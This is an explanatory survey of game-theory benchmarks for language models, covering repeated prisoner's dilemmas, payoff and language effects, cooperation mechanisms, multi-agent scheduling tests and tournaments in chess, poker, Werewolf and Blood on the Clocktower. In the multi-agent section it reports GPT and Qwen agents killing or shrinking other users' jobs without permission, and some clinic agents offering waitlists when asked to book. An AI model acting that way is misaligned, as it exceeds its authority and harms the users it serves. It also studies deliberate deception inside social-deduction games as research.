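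Trends across generations are easier to trust within the cheaper group, where the models faced the same opponents. OpenAI's Mini models fell eightfold, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline for OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3).

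The larger models don't follow these trends neatly. Cooperation rose from 23.0% with GPT-5.3 to 48.4% with GPT-5.4, but fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's successor may therefore cooperate more or less often than the model it replaces, and knowing the developer isn't enough to predict which.

### Personality or a failure to look ahead?

The clearest differences appear at the end of the ten-round games, when the models know that no further round will follow.

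| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns: cooperating to the end (Opus 4.6), cooperating until the last round (Gemini 3 Pro) and defecting throughout (GPT-5 Nano). By comparison, people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso calls these patterns "strategic personalities", attributes them to each developer's training, and suggests that cooperation may be a terminal value for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake. Opus 4.6's written reasoning does mention fairness more often than GPT-5 Nano's (4.7 versus 0.2 times per thousand words).

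Affonso concedes that the Claude models may simply not apply backward induction. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten, as one would expect if the model ignored the approaching end. (The rate was already well below 100%, presumably because many of the programs had been defecting.) A model that valued cooperation for its own sake could produce the same results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model, just before its last move, what it would gain by defecting and whether its opponent could still respond. If it answered correctly and cooperated anyway, that would at least show that it had noticed the opportunity.

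A player can defect in the last round without using backward induction, because defecting then scores higher whatever the opponent does. The player only has to notice that the game is ending. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own ten-round games. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round, including the last. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier, so it took only the first step of backward induction. Cooperation to the end is therefore not unique to Anthropic's models. In the table above, GPT-4.1's cooperation collapses in the last round much as Gemini 3 Pro's does.

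A model with a stable personality should also behave similarly in both studies, but Llama 3.3 70B did not. In Affonso's data, it cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2% of the time) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%). Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and usually defected after being exploited.

The first result pools ten games and the second comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, which may explain some of the conflict. The prompts and settings also differ. Affonso writes in the supplement that the letter for cooperation could change between rounds, which might cause errors if a model copies letters from the history. Whatever the cause, it seems safer to attribute these habits to a model in a particular harness than to the model alone.

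### Asking for a reply to every recent history

Two models that cooperate for ten rounds may have very different strategies, because the match only shows how they respond to cooperation. Pal and colleagues instead described each of the four possible previous rounds to a model and asked for its next move. They also asked for its opening move. They posed each question 50 times, without naming the game, and allowed only a one-letter answer.

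| Times cooperated out of 50 | Opening move | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The table shows that GPT-4o plays grim trigger, while Claude Sonnet 4 plays Forgiver, a strategy that offers cooperation again after both players have defected. If they played each other, both would cooperate in all ten rounds, so the match would not reveal the difference between their strategies.

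The replies also let researchers calculate how a strategy would do against opponents it has never met. Suppose Forgiver meets a program that always defects, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Forgiver cooperates and is exploited, defects in the next round, then sees that both defected and cooperates again. The program collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 points a round, exactly the payoff from mutual cooperation, so in an endless game the program gains nothing by defecting. If instead the game continues after each round with probability $p$, the program expects

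$$5 + p + 5p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{5+p}{1-p^2},$$

compared with $\frac{3}{1-p}$ from steady cooperation. The first amount is larger whenever $5 + p > 3(1+p)$, which is true for every $p$ below 1. Forgiver is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if the game never ends.

Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver whatever chance the prompt gave of the game ending after each round, even 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sensibly cooperated less as the expected length of the game fell, but neither their strategies nor Claude's were equilibria. Llama 3.3 70B switched to grim trigger once the prompt gave a chance of the game ending. Grim trigger is an equilibrium at every value tested, including 50%, the highest chance at which these payoffs can sustain cooperation.

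Whether a strategy is an equilibrium doesn't determine how well it scores, though. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 round robins among the five models' strategies, under different payoffs and stopping probabilities, and Claude Sonnet 4 won 12 of them. None of the other four was a constant defector in most of these settings, so Forgiver's weakness lowered its score only slightly.

The method is limited by its assumption that a model responds only to the last round. When the researchers described the last two rounds instead, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if it had been exploited in the round before. Covering two rounds of history takes 21 situations, and each further round multiplies that number by about four. A model may also respond differently to a history it has played through than to a one-line description of it.

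### Changing the language and the stakes

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translating the prompt changes how a model plays, which it would not if the model responded only to the payoffs. Its open-source harness runs the same games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Native speakers corrected the translations. The prisoner's dilemma used penalties instead of rewards, and the prompts told each agent to be cooperative or selfish.

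Language affected each model differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally received lower penalties in English, which points to more cooperation, while Mistral Large's penalties stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese. Except when both agents were selfish, telling them how many rounds they would play tended to lower the penalties, although backward induction implies that it should raise them.

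Buscemi and colleagues propose four scores for comparing models, which measure how much results vary between repeats, between languages, between rounds, and between harsh and mild payoffs. They treat a high score as bad on all four. That makes sense for repeats and languages, but a good player should respond to a change in payoffs, so a low payoff score could equally mean that the model fails to take the payoffs into account.

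*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) used the same harness and multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. This doesn't change the best replies or the equilibria, because an option that is better by 4 points is still better when the difference is 0.4 or 40. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games between them. As the stakes rose from lowest to highest, the share of players that the researchers classified as constant defectors fell from about 39% to 18%.

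They contrast this with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which constant defectors make up about 97% of the population at the highest stakes. In that model, players copy each other, and a player with payoff $\pi_a$ copies one with payoff $\pi_b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_b - \pi_a)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how sensitive players are to differences in payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so higher stakes make the imitators more sensitive and defection spreads. The language models weren't imitating anyone, so they had no reason to follow this prediction. What needs explaining is that they responded to the scale at all.

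Huynh and colleagues suggest that alignment training and human examples in the training data make models more cooperative when more is at stake. That is possible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training. Half of the agents had instructions to be cooperative, which could explain why unconditional cooperation was common at every stake, though not why defection fell as the stakes rose.

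The researchers repeated the experiment with three small open-weight models, over 30 rounds and with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation again rose from its level at the lowest stakes, but it peaked around multipliers of 1 and 10 and sometimes fell at higher ones. Language made a larger difference here, with constant defection accounting for 34% of the strategies in Arabic and 10% in Vietnamese.

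The exact shares of each strategy are less certain than the cooperation rates because the researchers inferred strategies from single games. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat equally well. About a quarter of the classifications they considered reliable had more than one label for this reason.

### Changing the rules to restore cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of changing a game's rules so that selfish players have a reason to cooperate, whereas the experiments described so far keep the rules fixed. It tests six recent models on the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named the higher one also pays the other $2. Each player therefore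 has a reason to undercut the other slightly, until both name $2.

In the one-shot versions of the *CoopEval* games, every model defected throughout, whether or not it reasoned before answering. This is consistent with the high cooperation rates in Affonso's repeated games, where defection can bring retaliation. *CoopEval* also instructed its agents to pursue their own payoffs.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

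- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with no known last round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their move to a third party whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** players may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The last two can remove the temptation to defect within a single game. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate their moves to it, but defects for anyone who delegates alone. If your opponent delegates, you get 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on your own. If your opponent defects, delegating and defecting both get you 1. Delegating is never worse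 than the alternatives, so a selfish player can safely choose it.

A contract can even make cooperation strictly dominant. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector must transfer 2 from its payoff to the other player. The defector then keeps 1 and the cooperator ends with 2. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Contracts and mediation were the most effective mechanisms. Repetition worked much less well when the co-players varied, perhaps because it depends on each player recognizing and responding to the other's strategy. The researchers also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation increased in these populations when the mechanisms were in place, so the models that cooperated generally did not earn less than those that didn't.

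These results show that the rules of a game partly explain a model's score. A model that defects in a one-shot game and accepts a good contract may be competently pursuing the same selfish goal in both.

### Scoring the group

Individual scores can also hide how badly the group did. Over ten rounds of the usual prisoner's dilemma, for example, a constant defector beats tit-for-tat, but together they earn only 23 of a possible 60 points. A joint score compares the group's total with the highest total it could have reached, but doesn't show which player won.

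*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) applies this idea to settings closer to office work. In one, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs for them, and the agents share an overnight computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible value. For comparison, a single agent called the coordinator receives everyone's requests and manages the whole budget. The coordinator has the same jobs and budget, so a lower score for the team suggests that its agents failed to work together rather than that they lacked skill at the task.

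Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other reached 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the Opus 5 coordinator. Without messages, the teams reached 7%. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. No agent was responsible for deciding whose jobs mattered most, and adding a team lead raised the score at every team size.

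A joint score has a blind spot too, because it ignores who gets what. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Paliskara and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the benefits were spread, using Jain's index:

$$J = \frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)},$$

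where $x_i$ is what user $i$ achieved. With four users, $J$ is 1 if all do equally well and 0.25 if one gets everything. Opus 5, which never interfered without permission, spread outcomes more evenly than the GPT models did.

Communication doesn't always help. In a second setting, patients' agents compete for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient is seen in time and the patient who lost the slot gets a new one. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. Even without messaging, the agents could read shared patient notes.

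Some of the gap between teams and coordinators in the clinic came from how willing the agents were to book appointments. Many of Claude Sonnet 5's agents offered patients a waitlist place or self-care advice instead. Stricter booking instructions, along with a reminder to use information from other callers, raised the Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. The coordinator achieved 74.2% with the original instructions, but it might also have improved with the new ones, so this comparison doesn't show that teams are better.

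More capable agents don't necessarily make a better group either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) scores populations of agents by how often they overload a shared resource whose capacity they don't know. More sophisticated agents can reduce the overload or add to it, depending on the ratio of capacity to population.

### From small games to other behavior

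The small games are famous, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about them or recalling what it has read. Buscemi and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and replaced the numerical payoffs with consequences such as starvation. Cooperation stayed high, but the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma when asked, so neutral labels can't be expected to hide a payoff structure that appears in many textbooks.

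A model's behavior in one game may also be a poor predictor of its behavior in another. In Affonso's data, models' demands in bargaining ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, with no relation to how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone choosing a model to negotiate on their behalf would learn more from its results in bargaining games than from its results in the prisoner's dilemma.

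Controlled games are best at showing how a change in the opponent, the stakes or the instructions affects a model's moves. For example, adding a single sentence about winning can be enough to make a cooperative model defect in every round. The games are much weaker evidence of how a model acquired a tendency. Developers change the data, training methods and model size between versions, often without saying how, so the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models can't be traced to any one of these changes.

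## Tournaments in board games, poker and social deduction

A researcher can work out by hand what a good player would do in a small repeated game, but not in chess or no-limit poker. Researchers who use larger games therefore rank models mostly by how often they beat each other, then study the game records to find out why some models win more.

### The first suites

Three collections of games from 2024 became models for later tournaments. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had language models play ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, liar's dice and a simplified poker, against each other and against a conventional search program. It scored a match by the difference between the two players' points as a share of the points at stake, so a model that wins seven games out of ten and loses three gets 0.4. Models of the time, including GPT-4, did badly in games without chance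 or hidden information and were more competitive in games of chance. Asking them to reason step by step didn't always help.

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games for larger groups, typically ten copies of the same model. In one game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, so lower numbers earned a better score. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first overall among 13 models, with 69.8 points out of 100.

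*LLMArena* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests models in seven games, including Texas hold'em and the cooperative card game Hanabi. It rates them with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for online team games. The researchers concluded that models most needed to improve at predicting opponents and working with teammates.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the conclusions describe the models of 2024 and say little about current ones.

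### Chess

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a competition site owned by Google, run Game Arena, which began with three games and many more matches. Google's own models lead in two of the three games, but the complete game records are public, so outsiders can check the results.

In the chess tournament, 11 models played 40 games per pair, for 2,200 games in all. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished about 300 Elo points ahead of third-placed o3, and GPT-5.2 came fourth. Three Claude models, rated between 122 and 236, finished above only DeepSeek V3.2.

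Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran the positions through Stockfish, a strong chess program, and converted its evaluations into win probabilities to see where the games were decided. The models were roughly even in the opening, and the gaps between them appeared in the middle of the game. Illegal moves also came mostly after the opening. The two Gemini models had to retry a move less than once in five games, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game. One common error was leaving the king in check. For the lowest-rated models, the rating therefore partly measures whether they can keep track of the pieces.

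The models may have been evenly matched in the opening because they were all repeating moves they had read about. When free to choose their openings, they all favored the Sicilian Defense, one of the most heavily documented. The researchers therefore ran a second tournament from 20 different positions, each reached after one move per side. The only change in the ranking was that the two Gemini models, whose ratings were too close to separate, swapped places. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one favorite opening, but it is a weak test of memorization. The 20 positions were among the most popular on the chess site Lichess, so the models had presumably read about those too. Starting with the back-row pieces shuffled would be a harder test.

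### Poker

The poker tournament used two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares five public ones, and may bet any number of their chips. Both players start every hand with 200 chips. Before each hand, one player must put in a small blind of 1 chip and the other a big blind of 2. The score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. A player who always folds loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands, because they alternate between losing the small blind and the big blind.

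Each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands, playing every deal twice with the cards swapped. Within each block of 100 hands, a model saw the full history of earlier hands, and the harness revealed both players' cards after every hand, even if one had folded. This gave models plenty of information for learning an opponent's habits. But the published scores are totals, so they don't show whether a model adapted or played well from the first hand.

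GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and was the only model with a winning record against every opponent. The next two were o3 (29.7) and Grok 4 (27.1). Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and took large sums from its weaker opponents.

GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, more than it would have lost by folding every time. Its losses equaled about two thirds of the six profitable models' combined winnings. A model's profit therefore depended heavily on how well it exploited one very weak player. If a stronger model had replaced GPT-5 mini, the order below first place might have been different.

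Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the chess leader, lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands. It even lost 65% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Judging by the hand records, it seems to have played too cautiously. When the opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded its big blind 44% of the time and re-raised 6% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time and re-raised 35% of the time. In a two-player game, a player who folds this often keeps losing the blinds.

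Playing more hands isn't enough, though. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98% of its hands, more often than any other model. The researchers suspect that much of the difference between models comes from the later betting rounds, but their detailed statistics cover only the first round.

The number of hands matters because luck plays a large part in poker. After 180,000 hands, GPT-5.2's score had a 95% interval of about 7 big blinds either way. An earlier online tournament, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. With that few hands, the interval would have been about 48 big blinds either way, and GPT-5.2's win rate would have been hard to tell from breaking even.

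### Werewolf

Werewolf adds conversation and teams. Eight players receive secret roles: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. The Werewolves know each other and choose a victim each night, while the Doctor protects someone and the Seer learns one player's role. During the day, the survivors talk for up to two rounds and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

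A model sees a log of public events and the information its role allows, and is instructed to put its team's victory above its own survival. It writes private reasoning before it speaks or votes. The researchers adjusted the standard rules, which had favored the village, and ran 31,472 games with eight models. They rated each model by its win rates in the different roles, giving more weight to roles that distinguished the models well.

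Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse as the Seer, perhaps because they revealed what they knew in ways that drew suspicion. GPT-5 mini was weak in every role. The researchers also estimated how replacing one model with another changes a team's win rate, and found that switching to Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised it in every role.

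More direct measures of skill were uninformative. For example, every model identified opponents with a precision of about 0.65. Players tend to agree on a target during the discussion and vote together, so a vote doesn't show what a model privately believed. Counting how often important roles survive is also misleading, since a team can win by sacrificing one.

### The chess champion that loses at poker

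Eight models played chess, poker and Werewolf. o3 and DeepSeek V3.2 played only chess and poker, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played only chess. For Werewolf, the table gives the researchers' ordinary Elo ratings, which rank the models in the same order as their main method.

| | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 1325 | −15.2 | 151 |
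| **Gemini 3 Flash Preview** | 1297 | +5.5 | 124 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 933 | +46.6 | 122 |
| **Grok 4** | 773 | +27.1 | 39 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 632 | −19.2 | 50 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 236 | +17.6 | 110 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 189 | +12.8 | 96 |

Ratings in different columns aren't comparable. For instance, the range in Werewolf is narrow partly because a model controls only one of eight seats and its teammates can make it lose.

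The chess and poker rankings put only 15 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, one more than unrelated rankings would on average. The poker and Werewolf rankings agree on 16 pairs, and the chess and Werewolf rankings agree on 21. With only eight models, even 21 could be partly luck. But the reversal at the top between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is not a sampling error, because their poker intervals are more than 50 big blinds apart.

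The rankings would agree much more closely than they do if all three games mainly measured a single strategic ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strategic play has several distinct parts. The results fit that conclusion, which may be right, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which models share a general ability and some repeat certain mistakes in particular games. Most poker advice is for tables of six or nine players, where folding most hands is correct, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview may have applied it to two-player poker, where playing most hands is correct. Adding a sentence about two-player strategy to the prompt and replaying the matches would test this. If the model then stopped losing, its earlier losses would be poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

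On either explanation, it would be a mistake to infer a model's skill at poker from its skill at chess.

### Ten games and 39 models

The platform has since grown. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports standings from November 2026 for 39 models across ten games. Five are board games with no hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, a bargaining game and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones, do have hidden information. In the last two, Word Association and Coin Game, each team is two copies of the same model. Werewolf is not included.

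The models played 147,015 matches, which cost about $1.4 million, under a scheduler that stopped lopsided pairings early. Plomecka and colleagues score each match as a win, draw or loss and give every game equal weight in one overall Elo rating. A poker match is now 100 hands, and only who finishes ahead matters, so large wins against weak players, which earned Grok 4 third place in the earlier tournament, no longer count for more than narrow ones.

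| | Overall rating | 95% interval | Best place in a single game | Worst place in a single game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 424 | 416–432 | 1st (six games) | 39th (Dots and Boxes) |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 361 | 354–368 | 2nd (two games) | 11th (checkers) |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 356 | 349–364 | 1st (Dots and Boxes) | 15th (Coin Game) |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 313 | 306–321 | 1st (poker) | 18th (Dark Hex) |
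| **GPT-5.5** | 284 | 277–290 | 1st (Coin Game) | 16th (Four in a Row) |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 63 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.59 against the runner-up. The same four models remain the top four whichever single game the researchers leave out, so the best models have a broad advantage. Lower rankings are much less meaningful, because neighboring models from 14th to 24th place are at most 9 points apart and their intervals often overlap.

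Gemini 4 Carbon came last in Dots and Boxes, even though it leads in four of the other board games. It wrote about 46,000 tokens (word fragments) per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have hit a length or time limit, in which case the result would reflect a technical failure more than poor play.

None of the top three has a poker rating, because the public poker data stop on October 8. Two Gemini models rank much higher in chess than in poker: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is 7th of 39 in chess but 27th of 28 in poker, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is 6th in chess and last in poker. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash does well in both, ranking 4th in chess and 5th in poker. Among the 28 models with poker ratings, the rank correlation between chess and poker is about 0.34, compared with 0.57 between chess and checkers. With more models included, chess and poker results no longer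 look unrelated, but chess ratings still predict poker ratings poorly.

The harness also affects these standings. When eight older models replayed their matches under an updated harness, their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 46 to 147. New opponents had also joined, which could have shifted the ratings, but the models that kept the old harness moved by no more than 27 points.

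### Profiles of six skills

An overall rating hides the differences between games, so Plomecka and colleagues also give each model a profile of six skills. They asked 15 AI researchers, all of them specialists in games or enthusiasts, to rate how much each game demands of each skill, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (decisive). These are the average ratings for five of the ten games:

| | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Hidden information | Other players' minds | Language |
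|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Dark Hex** | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| **Poker** | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| **Bargaining** | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| **Word Association** | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

A model's score for skill $d$ is then an average over the games $G$ it played:

$$s_d = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} m_g\, e_{g,d},$$

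where $e_{g,d}$ is the experts' rating and $m_g$ is how far the model's expected score in game $g$, averaged over the other models, lies above or below one half. A strong result in chess therefore adds a lot to a model's planning score and almost nothing to its language score. Finally, the researchers rescale each skill so that the best model gets 1 and the worst 0.

The experts skipped games they didn't know. All 15 rated chess, but only three each rated Lines of Action and Coin Game. Overall they agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.745 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For Dark Hex, which four experts rated, alpha was only 0.34.

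Some of the six skills overlap heavily. Across the ten games, the ratings for planning and tactics have a correlation of 0.92, and so do those for hidden information and other players' minds. A model that does well on one skill in either pair will almost automatically do well on the other. The language score comes mostly from Word Association, which accounts for more than two thirds of the total language rating. The profiles might be easier to interpret with three skills: board play, reasoning about hidden information and other players, and language.

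A profile can help someone choose a model for a particular task by showing differences that overall ratings don't. In an earlier release of the standings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. But in direct matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54, drew 1 and lost 13. Sol won at poker, 118 matches to 82, and at bargaining, 8 to 2 with 12 draws.

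But the same pair also exposes a weakness in the method. Opus 5 has the higher planning score, yet it lost all eight of its chess games against Sol, and the experts rated chess highest for planning. The experts described what a game demands of players in general, but a model that has read thousands of annotated chess games may rely on something other than planning.

### Lying and detecting lies as a team

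In Game Arena's Werewolf, different models have to share a team. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, podcast host Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf. In 386 games, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team.

The evil players know each other, but the good players don't know who is on which side. The evil team's leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon. Every role has its own power, and some of what players learn from their powers can be false, so even an honest player may spread wrong information.

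GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the best player. Its rating was about 430 Elo points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Patel writes that Astra wins about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. The Elo formula gives the same percentage for a 430-point lead, so Patel's figure may be calculated from the models' overall ratings rather than counted from games between the two.

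The game records are more revealing than the ratings. In one game, the Demon, played by Astra, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that gets clues about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power didn't require him to stay alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate. A good player whose power reveals the roles of executed players then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon now looked like an honest Investigator, and the good players trusted it until evil won.

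In another game, Opus 5.5 played an evil character who could become the new Demon if the old one died. The village had correctly identified the Demon, and she joined the vote against him. She also proposed that if his death didn't end the game, the village should next execute the player claiming to be the Saint, a good character whose execution makes evil win at once. The Saint was so sure the village had found the Demon that he agreed.

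These records are good evidence of deliberate deception because the models wrote down their plans in private before acting on them. A win rate alone doesn't show whether a model won by plotting or because its opponent was confused. However, Patel picked these games because they were striking, so they don't show how often such plots occur or fail.

The ratings also combine several skills. Astra could have gained its 430 points by lying better, detecting lies better or misunderstanding the rules less often. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than strangers would, and since they reason alike, a lie that fools one of them may fool the whole team. The sample is also modest. With ten models, for example, 386 games would average fewer than nine per pair.

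Separate win rates for the two sides help with the first problem. Clocktower Radio, another league for the same game, publishes them. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, are rated 1747 and 1743. Kimi wins 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo wins 88% as good and 58% as evil. Kimi seems to play both sides about equally well, and MiMo seems better than Kimi at finding the evil players. But the models have played only 34 and 26 matches, so the 16-point gap between their evil win rates could easily be chance.

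### Writing the player instead of playing

In all of these tournaments, the model chooses every move itself. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), models instead write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft: Brood War for them. Players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings, without taking turns. Each model has one hour to write its bot in C++, during which it can play practice games and read their records. After that, the bot plays without the model's help.

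Such a bot is a complete strategy in the game-theoretic sense. A researcher can read it and run it against any opponent as often as needed, as Axelrod could with the programs in his tournaments. However, the score mostly reflects the model's skill at programming, testing and deciding what to fix, and is weak evidence of how well the model itself reacts to an opponent during a game.

In the first version of StarSkirmish Bench, from September 2026, the models' bots played each other as well as bots written by people, and McPheeters rated them all with Elo. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) dropped the games between models. Each model now writes five bots in separate runs, and each bot plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, for a total of 1,170 games per model. The score is the average win rate. McPheeters can therefore add a new model without replaying the other models'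 games.

GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with win rates between 37% and 39%. Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against the three best bots written by people, so models could still score much higher on this test. In the September version, Astra and Opus 5.5 were nearly tied. McPheeters then changed the harness, the reasoning effort and the scoring at the same time, so it isn't clear why Astra pulled ahead.

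The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra began facing them early in the hour, while its bot was still losing to them. Practicing against strong opponents might be useful, or better programmers might just be more likely to do it. Claude Fable 5.1 practiced almost entirely against weaker bots and still scored 37. Luck also plays a part. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model is unreliable.

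In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models play the same game directly, and the game continues while they reason. Older models tended to play as if they were taking turns, and opponents destroyed them while they were still thinking. A finished bot doesn't have this problem because the model did its thinking before the game.

### Relative and absolute strength

A round robin with enough games is good evidence of which models beat which others under the same rules and harness, but much weaker evidence of how well any of them plays. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, which describes another Werewolf tournament, warns that finishing last didn't make a model bad at Werewolf, because the tournament included only models that already played reasonably well.

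Measuring a model's absolute strength requires a standard from outside the pool. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had models play Stockfish at several skill levels, though they caution that the estimates are less reliable for models whose strength falls outside that range. Two games in the ten-game suite offer a stricter standard because their outcomes under perfect play are known. The first player can force a win in Four in a Row on the usual board, and checkers ends in a draw. An evaluator could therefore count how often a model moving first in Four in a Row gives up its forced win.

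Swerdlow's results show that a model can consistently beat other models without playing well. GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, won all 18 of its matches, but Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above a beginner's level.

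## Fair conditions of play: seats, luck, roles and instructions

In Affonso's bargaining games, some models ask for half of the total and others for about a third. An equal split is fair behavior, which researchers may want to measure, but it doesn't show that the test itself is fair. Models can be greedy or generous whether or not they compete under fair conditions.

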